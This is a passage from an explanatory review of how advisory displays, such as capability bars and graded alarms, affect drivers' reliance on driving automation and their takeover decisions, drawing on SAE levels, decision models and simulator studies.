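# How advisory displays affect human reliance on driving automation and takeover decisions

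## What advisory displays are and how reliance on automation is measured

Many cars on sale today can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of road. They do this better in some places than in others, so the driver has to decide when to let them. An advisory display is a signal inside the car that informs or advises the driver about this decision without making it. It can be a bar on the instrument panel, a coloured light or a spoken suggestion. Researchers study whether drivers with these displays hand over and take back control at better moments than drivers without them.

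A driver might use automation on a twelve-minute motorway drive. For the first four minutes, the lane markings are clean, the automation keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and a bar next to the speedometer stays near the top. Then roadworks come into view, where yellow temporary lines cross the old white ones. The car's software becomes less certain where the lane is, and the bar drops to about a third. No alarm sounds, and the car is still in its lane. The driver can take the wheel before the cones begin, leave the automation on and watch it closely, or carry on as before. Five minutes later the roadworks end and the bar rises again. The driver can then turn the automation back on if it is off, watch it less closely if it is on, or carry on as before.

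The drive is invented, but the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists work zones, degraded road markings, temporary markings and snow among the conditions in which studies have found limitations in partially automated cars and their sensors.

### What the driver owes at Level 2 and Level 3

How much freedom the driver has in those roadworks depends on the kind of automation. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard engineers usually cite as J3016. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for advisory displays, because at both levels the machine can steer and brake but a human may still have to take over.

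At Level 2 (partial automation), the system controls both steering and speed. The driver does the rest, which includes watching for events that the system cannot recognise, supervising it throughout and stepping in when it makes a mistake. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, summarises this as "You Drive, You Monitor". SAE International also makes the driver responsible for deciding when it is appropriate to switch the system on and off. The choice in the roadworks is therefore already part of the driver's formal role, and an advisory display helps the driver make it.

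At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for. The driver may look away, or even watch a film, but must respond when the system requests a takeover. Under J3016, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. An interview about the standard in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), gives a stricter condition, that the car must handle every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself and hand over only afterwards.

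J3016 distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. In its example, a person who hears a fire alarm and reacts was receptive to it but need not have been monitoring it. Level 2 drivers have to monitor, while Level 3 drivers only have to be receptive. This is a problem for purely visual displays, because a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film has no obligation to look at the bar and may not see it fall.

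The levels describe the role that a design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who reads messages behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still its driver and is neglecting that role. According to the Congressional Research Service, Level 2 reached the market in the mid-2010s, and Level 3 followed in 2021 but remains limited to select models. Its availability may even be shrinking, as Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW has left the feature off its facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand. Much of the simulator research concerns Level 3, so participants are often allowed to do things behind the wheel that few real drivers are.

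### Four kinds of message

Cars can send drivers several sorts of message about automation, and the research literature does not always keep them apart.

A takeover request is a signal that requires the driver to resume control, usually within a few seconds. J3016 gives an example similar to the roadworks drive. A Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured, and continues by using its map and the vehicle in front. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the system issues a takeover request, having given the driver no earlier signal.

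A capability display would have filled the gap. It continuously shows how reliable or certain the automation is in the present situation, as the bar did in the opening drive. It does not recommend an action, so the driver has to work out what a bar at one third means for the next kilometre and then decide what to do.

A control recommendation is advice on whether the human or the automation should drive now. The driver doesn't have to work this out, but can still refuse the advice. Both "let the car drive" and "take the wheel" are control recommendations, whereas a takeover request is always for the human to take control.

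Advice on a manoeuvre concerns what the car should do next, and may not specify whether the driver or the automation should do it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied such suggestions for choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. Drivers in their simulator were free to follow a suggestion or not. When drivers had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones according to their own ratings of gain and loss, weighted by the automation's accuracy. With less time to weigh the advice, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving clear, whatever the automation had suggested.

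Capability displays, control recommendations and manoeuvre advice therefore count as advisory, and a takeover request does not. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a Level 2 driver who sees the bar collapse can choose whether to leave the system on but not whether to supervise it. Adaptive automation, a rival approach discussed in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), takes the decision away from the driver. The car changes how much it automates according to the road and the driver's state.

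### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Most of this research rests on a definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a later review, describes this as the most widely adopted definition in the field.

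Reliance is the act of leaving the automation in control. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A driver may trust the system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the driver's confidence in their own driving also matter. Surveys of car owners are consistent with this. The Congressional Research Service reports that a quarter to a third of owners of partially automated cars rarely use the optional automation, and that their reasons include safety worries, but also not knowing how it works and simply wanting to drive.

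Researchers sometimes infer trust from behavior. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), drivers mostly did nothing when a test car they had been led to treat as automated swerved around a hazard that appeared suddenly. The paper concludes from this that the drivers trusted the system, although the study included no trust questionnaire. That may be right, since earlier work had linked higher trust to slower takeovers and to inaction, but surprised drivers would also do nothing.

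Compliance is narrower than reliance and means following a warning or recommendation when one is given. A driver who obeys every takeover request but otherwise never touches the wheel complies perfectly and also relies on the automation almost completely, even during a silent failure, when the automation goes wrong without warning. A capability display gives no instructions to comply with, so a study of one has to measure reliance instead.

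Over-reliance is leaving the automation in control when the human would do better, and under-reliance is driving manually when the automation would do better. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, with examples from outside driving. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

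### Do trust ratings and reliance move together?

Several earlier driving studies found a correlation between how much drivers trusted the automation and how much they monitored it, but others found none. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured both throughout a drive. In a simulator of a Level 3 car, 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving each drove the same 33 km of motorway three times. They had YouTube on a tablet and no information about the system's limits. Eight times per drive, they rated aloud how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7. The researchers also counted how often drivers switched the automation off, and used eye-tracking glasses to measure how much of the time they spent looking at the video.

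The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. For the second drive, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. They also told drivers that half their pay depended on their performance, though everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77, manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time drivers spent on the video fell from 42% to 27%.

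Attitude and behaviour therefore moved together on average, but this does not establish that the drivers whose trust fell furthest were the ones who took over most. The second drive also combined higher stakes, from rain and money, with a swerving car, which is evidence that the automation has got worse. The design therefore cannot separate a response to danger from a response to poor performance. The low-risk drive always came first, but it seems fair to argue, as Ebinger and colleagues do, that this order should have worked against their result, because trust normally grows with use.

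In the third drive the automation failed twice, each time swerving strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust dropped by roughly a third whether the failures came early or late in the drive. Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising for some time. Monitoring increased and then returned to its earlier level without such a long recovery. Drivers may therefore look back at the film before their trust has fully recovered, though the researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the difference is real. The gaze data came in one-minute blocks, which are coarse for comparing timing. Researchers who collect only trust ratings in a display study could still misjudge what drivers were doing in those minutes.

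### The reliance fraction and what it leaves out

The usual single number for reliance is the reliance fraction, the time for which the automation was on divided by the time that has elapsed:

reliance fraction = engaged time ÷ elapsed time

The fraction of driving time with the automation on runs from 0, for a drive entirely by hand, to 1. If the driver in the opening example has the automation on for 7 of the 12 minutes, the fraction is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. Researchers working with US Army driving data extended the measure to give a value at every moment of the drive. Suppose the driver uses the automation for the first four minutes, steers by hand through the five minutes of roadworks, and switches it on again for the last three. The running value is 1.0 at minute four, 0.44 at minute nine and 0.58 at the end.

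The final figure does not show whether the automation was on for the right seven minutes. If the human drives better in the roadworks and the automation drives better everywhere else, the driver just described got every minute right. A second driver starts by hand, switches the automation on at minute two, leaves it on through the roadworks and takes over at minute nine, when the road is clear again. This driver also uses the automation for seven minutes and gets the same figure of 0.58, but the wrong party was driving for ten of the twelve minutes.

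To tell these drivers apart, each stretch of the drive has to go into one of four cells.

| | The automation would have driven better | The human would have driven better |
|---|---|---|
| **The automation drove** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The human drove** | Under-reliance | Appropriate manual driving |

The second driver has five minutes in the over-reliance cell and five in the under-reliance cell. A display that only made people use the automation more would shift time from the bottom row to the top, reducing under-reliance but increasing over-reliance. A good display has to encourage use when the automation can handle the situation and discourage it when it can't.

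The table is hard to fill in because logs record who drove, but not whether the driver or the automation would have driven better. Experimenters mostly handle this by building the answer into the scenario, for example with a stretch of road where they know the automation will fail. Nobody has that knowledge on a public road. The table also gives every minute equal weight, even though one minute of over-reliance at the wrong spot can end in a crash, while one minute of under-reliance may only require some effort from the driver. It also has no category for drivers who leave the automation on and monitor it closely. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as on or off is a simplification.

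### The other outcome measures

Experiments on advisory displays therefore report several further measures, most of which concern what happens around a change of control.

Takeover time is measured from a request or an event to the driver's first deliberate control action. In a silent failure there is no request, so timing has to start at the failure itself or when the hazard becomes visible. Experimenters may also stop timing at different points, such as when the driver's hands touch the wheel or when the steering angle or brake pedal passes some threshold. Two takeover times are comparable only if they use the same start and end points. A short time is not always good, since a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer badly.

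Minimum time to collision gives more information about how the takeover went. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car 50 metres from a stopped lorry and closing at 25 metres per second has two seconds left. The minimum is the lowest value during the encounter, and a low one means a near miss. People care most about collisions, but a small study may include so few that a display looks safer only by chance.

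A missed takeover is one where the driver fails to respond in the time available. Studies should report missed takeovers alongside takeover time, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time, and averaging only the drivers who did respond can make takeovers seem fast even with a poor display. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports that drivers generally reacted faster and missed fewer takeovers when the request appeared on a head-up display, in the driver's line of sight, than on a display lower down.

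The opposite error is an unnecessary takeover, in which the driver takes the wheel when the automation would have handled the situation. Ebinger and colleagues counted 1.32 takeovers per drive in sunshine with a highly reliable system, and some of these were probably unnecessary. Studies that test only emergencies cannot detect this error because every takeover in them is necessary. A display that frightened drivers into taking over constantly would score well in such studies.

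Glance data record whether the driver was looking at the road, the mirrors, the display or a film. They are the main evidence of whether drivers supervise the automation while it is on, which the reliance fraction does not measure. This evidence is indirect, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. A display that draws many glances may also be taking them away from the road.

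## Why graded advice could improve the decision about who drives

Researchers need a rule for who should have been driving before they can call a stretch of driving over-reliance or under-reliance. Sheridan and Parasuraman offered the basis for one in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). They decide whether a human or a machine is the better choice for detecting failures by comparing expected costs, which they calculate from the error rates of both, the probability of a failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

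A driver's choice has the same form, except that changing over has a cost of its own. A driver who is letting the automation drive should take over when

pₐ × Lₐ − pₕ × Lₕ > K

- pₐ is the probability that the automation makes a serious error on the next stretch of road, and Lₐ is the loss if it does.
- pₕ and Lₕ are the same two quantities for the human.
- K is the cost of switching, which includes the effort, the interruption and the risk of a clumsy handover.

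Suppose a serious error counts as a loss of 1,000 units whoever makes it, and taking over counts as a loss of 100. In the roadworks, the automation has a 20% chance of a serious error and the driver a 1% chance. The expected losses are 200 and 10, and the difference of 190 is more than 100, so the driver should take over. On the clear road beforehand, the automation's chance of error is 0.1%, so its expected loss is 1 against the driver's 10, and the driver should leave it on. Taking over becomes the better choice when pₐ rises above 11%. Going back to the automation usually takes only a button press, so K should be smaller for that switch. If it is 5 units, the 9-unit reduction in expected loss on the clear road justifies switching back.

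A capability display informs the driver about only one term in the rule, pₐ. Drivers still have to judge their own chance of error, how serious an error would be and how much trouble the switch would be.

### What an on-off warning discards

The software behind a warning may have a continuous estimate of the chance of failure, pₐ. An on-off warning tells the driver only whether this estimate is above or below a cutoff chosen by the designer. With a cutoff of 10%, a 12% chance of failure and an 80% chance set off the same alarm. An on-off warning therefore gives drivers little information for developing what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability.

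The loss matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the driver must intervene on 10 of 1,000 stretches of road. An on-off warning sounds on 90% of those 10 and, falsely, on 5% of the other 990. A graded version splits the same warnings into a strong level (60% of the 10 and 0.5% of the 990) and a mild level (30% and 4.5%). These numbers and the costs below are illustrative.

| Signal | Stretches that need intervention | Stretches that do not | Chance that intervention is needed |
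|---|---|---|---|
| On-off warning | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Strong level | 6 | 4.95 | 55% |
| Mild level | 3 | 44.55 | 6% |
| No warning (either version) | 1 | 940.5 | 0.1% |

The on-off warning catches nine of the ten, yet about 85% of its alarms are false, because 5% of 990 is far more than 90% of 10. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give a similar example from airport security. A scanner is correct for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are real. People find this calculation hard, partly because they neglect how rare the event is. After many false alarms, people also tend to respond late or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

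The graded version catches the same nine stretches and gives the same number of false alarms, so it needs no better sensors. If the penalties are still 1,000 units for a failure and 100 for a takeover, and a driver who takes over always copes, taking over is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10%. A driver who obeys every on-off warning makes 58.5 takeovers and experiences one failure, for a total penalty of 6,850 units. A driver who takes over only at the strong level makes about 11 takeovers and experiences four failures, for a total of 5,095. The second total is lower because making nearly 48 fewer takeovers outweighs the three extra failures.

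This gain depends on the penalties assigned to takeovers and failures. If a takeover carries a penalty of only 50 units, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5%, so the driver should take over at both warning levels. Grading changes the best choice only when the driver's cutoff lies between 6% and 55%. Where a failure could kill someone, the cutoff may be far below 6%, and it would be dangerous to treat a mild warning as permission to carry on.

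Drivers can also watch more closely, a response between taking over and carrying on. Suppose this adds 10 units to the total each time and lets the driver catch two failures in three. Taking over at the strong level and watching closely at the mild one brings the total down to about 3,770 units, compared with 5,185 for watching closely at every on-off warning. The case for grading is therefore stronger when drivers can also vary their response by degree. Level 2 drivers are supposed to supervise closely all the time, but in practice their attention varies, and a falling bar could direct it to the stretches that need it.

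A warning with levels like these is called a likelihood alarm. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one with four levels, from no signal to an urgent alarm. People performed better with it than with an on-off alarm, according to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). A capability display extends this idea by replacing the levels with a continuous scale.

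### How preference builds up and why people stay with their last choice

The expected-cost rule describes what a driver should do, whereas Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, try to describe what people do. They start from decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention moves between possible outcomes and a preference builds until it crosses a threshold. They extend the theory from single decisions to a series in which each choice affects what the person sees next.

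Their model repeats the same few calculations at every step. The operator's belief about the automation moves part of the way towards its true capability:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) ÷ b

Here b measures how poorly the interface conveys capability. At b = 1 it conveys it perfectly, and at b = 100 an operator can barely sense a gradual change. Trust then moves towards belief:

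new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random variation

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means trust changes slowly. Self-confidence in manual control follows the same equations, with the operator's own capability in place of the automation's. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator who is using the automation switches to manual control only when preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode, so two people with the same preference can be using different modes because of what they chose earlier.

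The roadworks can serve as an example, with Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 and no random variation. The automation's capability drops from 1 to 0.2, while the driver's self-confidence stays at 0.7. If b is 2, trust falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and then 0.35, and the driver takes over at the fourth step, when trust first falls more than 0.27 below self-confidence. If b is 10, the driver takes over at the thirteenth step. The model does not specify how long a step would last in a car, but a clearer display should make the driver take over sooner.

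Gao and Lee also distinguish automation whose capability people can always see from automation they can judge only while using it. Lane-keeping is the second kind, because a driver steering by hand cannot tell how well the car would have steered. In their simulations, operators who could see capability only during use were slower to return to automation that had recovered from a fault. A capability display that stays on during manual driving would let drivers judge the automation without using it. The model therefore gives a reason to expect less under-reliance after the roadworks as well as less over-reliance in them.

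The supporting data come from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control as faults appeared in one or the other. Some heard sound linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee set b at 2 for the sound and 10 for the noise, and the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They chose these values partly to fit the same data, so the model described how people behaved but did not predict it.

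In one condition, setting θ alone to zero cut the fit from 79% to 6%, while setting s alone to 1, so that trust follows belief at once, lowered it only to 77%. In these data, people seem to have stuck with their choices mainly because they needed a clear difference before switching, and less because their trust was slow to change.

### Where the argument could fail

The plant operators usually spent either all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic control. Drivers may likewise reduce a scale to yes or no, for example by always taking over when the bar drops below half. Using a cutoff can be reasonable, since the expected-cost rule also produces one, but a driver who never moves it gets little more from the bar than from an alarm. With a scale, drivers can move their cutoff when the traffic is heavy or they are tired, whereas the designer of an on-off warning sets one cutoff for everybody.

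Drivers also need time to use the advice. Those in Zhang and colleagues' simulator stopped weighing it when they had to decide quickly. A display can therefore help a driver weigh the options only if the software's estimate drops before the problem arrives. If the estimate drops only as the car starts to drift, a continuous bar has no advantage over an alarm, and may do worse because it takes longer to read.

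Drivers may also misjudge their own chance of error. Suppose the driver in the roadworks is drowsy and has a 15% chance of a serious error but believes it is 1%. The automation's chance is still 20%. The true difference in expected loss is 50 units, less than the cost of switching, so the driver should leave the automation on. But the driver believes the difference is 190 units and takes over, even if the display shows pₐ accurately.

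Evidence from outside driving suggests that people make this sort of error. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI predictions, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they had too little confidence in the AI. The best policy there was to automate the cases where the AI's confidence was high and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This is a reason to consider control recommendations from a controller that computes the better choice in real time, although such a controller also has to estimate how well the driver would do.

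### Laboratory evidence that likelihood information helps

Experiments in other fields have tested whether people use imperfect automation better when they know how likely it is to be right. One of the more encouraging is a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Luo, Du and Yang describe in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*. Instructor pilots flew 28 short simulated flights with a system that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Those who saw updated information about the system's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. This information was close to a capability display, because the confidence changed with the situation and the pilots had to decide how to respond.

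Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave participants an aid for telling friendly soldiers from others. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the "unknown" answers were. Du and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both report that these participants relied on the aid more appropriately.

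In their own experiment, Du and colleagues tested which probabilities to give people. Sixty students used a joystick to steer a drifting circle while checking drone photographs for a person, with help from an automated detector. They could see only one task's display at a time, and each switch took half a second. One group learned the detector's overall success rate. Another learned its predictive values, which are the chance that an alert is real and the chance that there is no threat when the detector gives no alert. The third learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which are how often the detector is right when a threat is present and when there is none.

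When the less reliable detector was silent, the situation was safe 92% of the time. Participants who knew the predictive values accepted its silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall success rate and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. That last group also had the lowest combined score on the two tasks. The groups differed significantly in reliance but not in trust ratings.

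The study has two weaknesses as evidence for advisory displays. Every group received likelihood information, so the study cannot show that any kind is better than none. Du and colleagues also treat 92% as the optimal rate of reliance when the detector's silence is right 92% of the time. But under the expected-cost rule, someone who faces the same odds and costs each time should rely on the detector either always or never.

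### Laboratory evidence that it does not

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants that an automated monitor was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable. The participants did no better than people in an earlier study who had not known this, and their trust was no more appropriate. This is weak evidence because it compares separate studies. Du and colleagues offer another explanation, that the figures were in effect hit rates, which people cannot act on without also knowing how often failures occur.

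That explanation does not fit the experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which participants looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely a given return was to be a target. This kind of information, a predictive value, should be the easiest to use, but participants became no better at telling targets from noise.

Bartlett and McCarley's experiments are the most direct challenge to graded advice. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mainly blue or mainly orange, when each dot had a 52% chance of being one color and a 48% chance of being the other. They had help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In one experiment the aid gave only its answer, and in two others it added an estimate of signal strength. It improved performance by about the same amount with or without the estimate. Participants' performance was closest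 to the two least efficient of seven mathematical models of how two judges could combine their opinions.

People can lose accuracy by combining an aid's advice badly with their own judgment. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone, the aid is right 93% of the time, and their errors are independent. With the best weighting of the two judgments, the pair can be right about 95.5% of the time. In a much less efficient model, the person in effect tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, and the pair is right 86.5% of the time, which is worse than always following the aid.

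That work tested the plain and graded versions in separate experiments, but a follow-up makes presentation a less likely explanation for the results. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) used the same task to test raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar with every format and well below the best possible. Bartlett's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, which includes both sets of experiments, also varied the aid's reliability. People came closer to ideal performance with a 60% reliable aid, but only because the ideal use of a very poor aid is to ignore it.

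Graded alarms have a mixed record too. Bartlett and McCarley list several studies besides Sorkin's in which graded alarms helped, and two in which they did not. In a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe found that a more sensitive alarm, which produced more false alarms, made people worse at their other tasks, and that adding a likelihood level did not reduce the harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two-level and four-level alarms in a simulated baggage check. With a 90% reliable system, people using the four-level alarm were worse at distinguishing dangerous bags from safe ones than the system alone. The study had only six participants at each level of reliability, so this result may not replicate.

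Likelihood information may help people direct their attention more than it helps them judge ambiguous evidence, which would make the findings easier to reconcile. Participants in the dot and sonar tasks had to combine the aid's advice with their own judgment of the same material, and the extra information helped them little. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the groups detected threats about equally well, but those with more useful information scored better on the joystick task because they spent less time on needless checks. This does not explain every result, particularly Colcombe's.

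When the bar drops, a driver has to look up from a film, which takes attention, and decide whether faint lane markings are good enough for the automation, which takes judgement. There should be more room to improve attention than judgement, particularly at Level 3. At Level 2, however, a high bar could encourage drivers to stop checking when their role requires them to keep doing so.

### What the theory predicts for drivers

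The predictions depend on whether drivers adjust their response to the level of the display or reduce it to a fixed cutoff.

| Outcome | If drivers use the scale | If drivers apply a fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Use of the automation follows its capability, and its total share of the drive may go up or down | Use changes only when the display crosses the cutoff |
| Takeover timing | Drivers take over earlier when the display drops early, and at a higher reading when the stakes are higher | Takeovers bunch at one reading |
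| Over-reliance | Falls wherever the display registers the problem | Falls only below the cutoff |
| Under-reliance | Falls, because drivers can see that the automation has recovered | Falls only once the display is back above the cutoff |
| Unnecessary takeovers | Fewer than with an on-off warning that catches as many failures | About as many as with an on-off warning at the same cutoff |

Earlier takeovers make takeover time harder to measure. A driver who takes the wheel as the bar falls may never receive a takeover request, and so has no takeover time in a study that measures it from the request. Drivers who keep the automation on but watch it more closely should respond faster to requests and miss fewer of them.

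A display could do harm in a silent failure, when the automation fails while the bar is high. The high bar gives the driver a reason to trust the automation and look elsewhere, so they will probably respond later than a driver with no display. In the example of 1,000 stretches, one such failure occurs among the 941.5 stretches without a warning. An experiment in which the display drops before every failure cannot detect this delay.

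## Simulator experiments on continuous displays of what the automation can handle

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car a set distance behind the one in front, but its braking is limited, and drivers often misjudge what it can do. *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, a 2005 simulator study by Seppelt, Lees and Lee, examined two ways the system can fail. In heavy traffic, the car in front braked harder than the system could, and in rain, the sensors lost their signal. Drivers relied on the system more in traffic than in rain, and were then slower to respond when the car in front braked.

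Two of the same researchers later displayed those limits as a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen (Seppelt and Lee, 2006, *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*). The shape sinks as the gap to the car in front shrinks, grows taller as the time to collision shortens, and widens as the closing speed rises. A driver closing fast on another car sees a triangle grow towards a set of dashed lines. When it crosses them, the system has reached its braking limit of 0.28 times the acceleration due to gravity. The yellow fades towards grey in rain, and the shape freezes whenever the radar drops out.

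Twenty-four people aged 25 to 40 each made four 20-minute drives, two manually and two with cruise control available. In traffic, drivers with the display relied on the system more appropriately and switched it off before problems arose. When a situation exceeded the system's braking limit, they braked sooner and more consistently than those without it, and had no collisions.

Seppelt and Lee concluded that "Informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers." Their experiment cannot show which is better, because it compared the display with no display and gave no driver a warning. The gain in reliance they report was also in traffic, where a driver who looks up can see the car ahead braking. Rain only makes a failure more likely, and gives the driver nothing as definite to check the display against.

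Their later paper, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), adds that continuous feedback on how close the automation is to its limits can get drivers to act early, provided that the designer keeps the visual and mental effort of reading it low. The visual effort may be small, at least for simple systems. When FHWA, the US federal highway agency, tested displays for Level 1 cruise control, which handles speed but not steering, no recorded glance at a display lasted longer than 0.73 seconds.

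### Displays of the software's confidence

The yellow shape shows a situation on the road, which the driver can check by looking through the windscreen. Other designs show the software's confidence level without the reason for it. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a face with an uncertain expression and a hand gesture, which appeared when the automation's confidence fell. Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* that drivers who saw it were more likely to recognise that the automation could fail. These drivers also had more time to spare before a collision when it did fail.

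Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, gave some of their 59 drivers a scale showing how well the car could drive itself in snow. On average, these drivers took control faster than the others when they had to, and spent more time looking away from the road. Helldin and colleagues saw this as a benefit because drivers could do other things without losing safety, but that holds only as long as the scale is accurate.

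In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) displayed the automation's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Takeovers were safer, but workload went up and drivers did worse at their other task. Drivers who have to keep reading a display lose some of the freedom that the automation was supposed to give them.

### A falling scale against a six-second warning

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, compared a scale with a plain takeover request. The findings above do not show which works better. The study's 36 drivers were aged 25 to 30 and had never used cruise control that adjusts to traffic or a system that steers. The simulated car had both, making it a Level 2 vehicle. Drivers followed another car at 50 miles per hour with their hands off the wheel and could earn money on a word-matching task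 on a tablet.

Nineteen drivers received a takeover request six seconds before each failure, consisting of a picture of hands on a steering wheel and a two-second beep. The other 17 had a reliability display of seven bars, which Hopkins adapted from Helldin and colleagues. The display fell to level five at 26 seconds before a failure, level four at 20 seconds and level three at 14 seconds. At six seconds it dropped below a red line, turned orange and sounded the same beep. Both groups also drove without any display.

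Hopkins simulated two types of failure. In the predictable one, the car reached a junction and followed the edge line into a turning lane when it should have gone straight on. Drivers had learned that this could happen at junctions, and they could see a junction coming. In the unpredictable one, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason. Takeover time was measured from the failure to when the driver switched off the steering system by pressing a button or turning the wheel more than five degrees. Drivers could also take over before the failure.

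| Failure | Display | Drivers who took over before the failure | Average takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Takeover request | 37% | 0.65 s before |
| Predictable | Reliability display | 94% | 3.02 s before |
| Unpredictable | Takeover request | 41% | 0.56 s before |
| Unpredictable | Reliability display | 82% | 2.71 s before |

Without a display, drivers took over on average between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds after the failure. They took over clearly earlier with either display, and roughly two seconds earlier with the bars than with the request. Drivers with the bars also steered more smoothly after the predictable failure, but after the unpredictable one their steering was not significantly better than that of drivers with the request.

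The averages in the table are easier to interpret when measured from the beep, which came six seconds before the failure. Drivers with the bars took over about three seconds after the beep, while drivers with only the request took more than five. Most drivers with the bars therefore seem to have waited for the red line instead of taking over during the 20 seconds in which the scale was falling. This was a sensible reading of the instructions, since Hopkins had told them that the automation was safe to use down to that line. They seem to have treated the line as a fixed cutoff, which would make a scale much less useful, but the falling bars had evidently prepared them to take over. Their hands were on the wheel about one second after the beep, compared with two to three seconds for drivers with only the request.

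A few very early takeovers may be missing from these figures. Hopkins left out drives in which the steering system had not been on for the full 20 seconds before the failure, which would exclude anyone who took over as soon as the display reached level five. At most eight of the 144 drives were left out for this reason or because the driver had not followed instructions.

Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison put the takeover request at a disadvantage. Every approach to the red line ended in a failure, so the bars effectively gave drivers a longer warning that was never wrong. To detect unnecessary takeovers, the experiment would also need drives in which the scale fell and recovered without a failure.

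### Announced drop-outs and silent failures

Gaspar and colleagues did include such cases. At the University of Iowa, 60 drivers aged 25 to 40 spent about 40 minutes in a simulator with automation that steered and controlled speed, while they answered trivia questions on a tablet for a promised bonus. One group had only an icon, which was green while the automation was on and changed to a red steering wheel, with an audible warning, when the driver had to take over. A second group also had a bar under the icon. The bar dropped to a yellow middle level five seconds before the takeover request and to a red minimum when the request came. The third group had the same icon and bar, plus a chime when the bar turned yellow.

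The bars that Gaspar and colleagues call continuous had only three readings, which makes them closer to a graded alarm. A yellow bar signaled a real failure in six cases out of ten. In those six, the automation lost the lane markings and the takeover request came when the car drifted onto the shoulder. In the other four, the bar recovered after five seconds.

After a takeover request, both groups with a bar looked up from the tablet sooner than the group without one. Takeover time was measured from the request until the driver had full manual control through the wheel, the brake or a button. The group with the chime took over significantly faster than each of the others, but the report gives no significant difference between the silent bar and no bar. It seems that drivers busy with trivia did not reliably notice a small bar changing colour unless a chime accompanied it.

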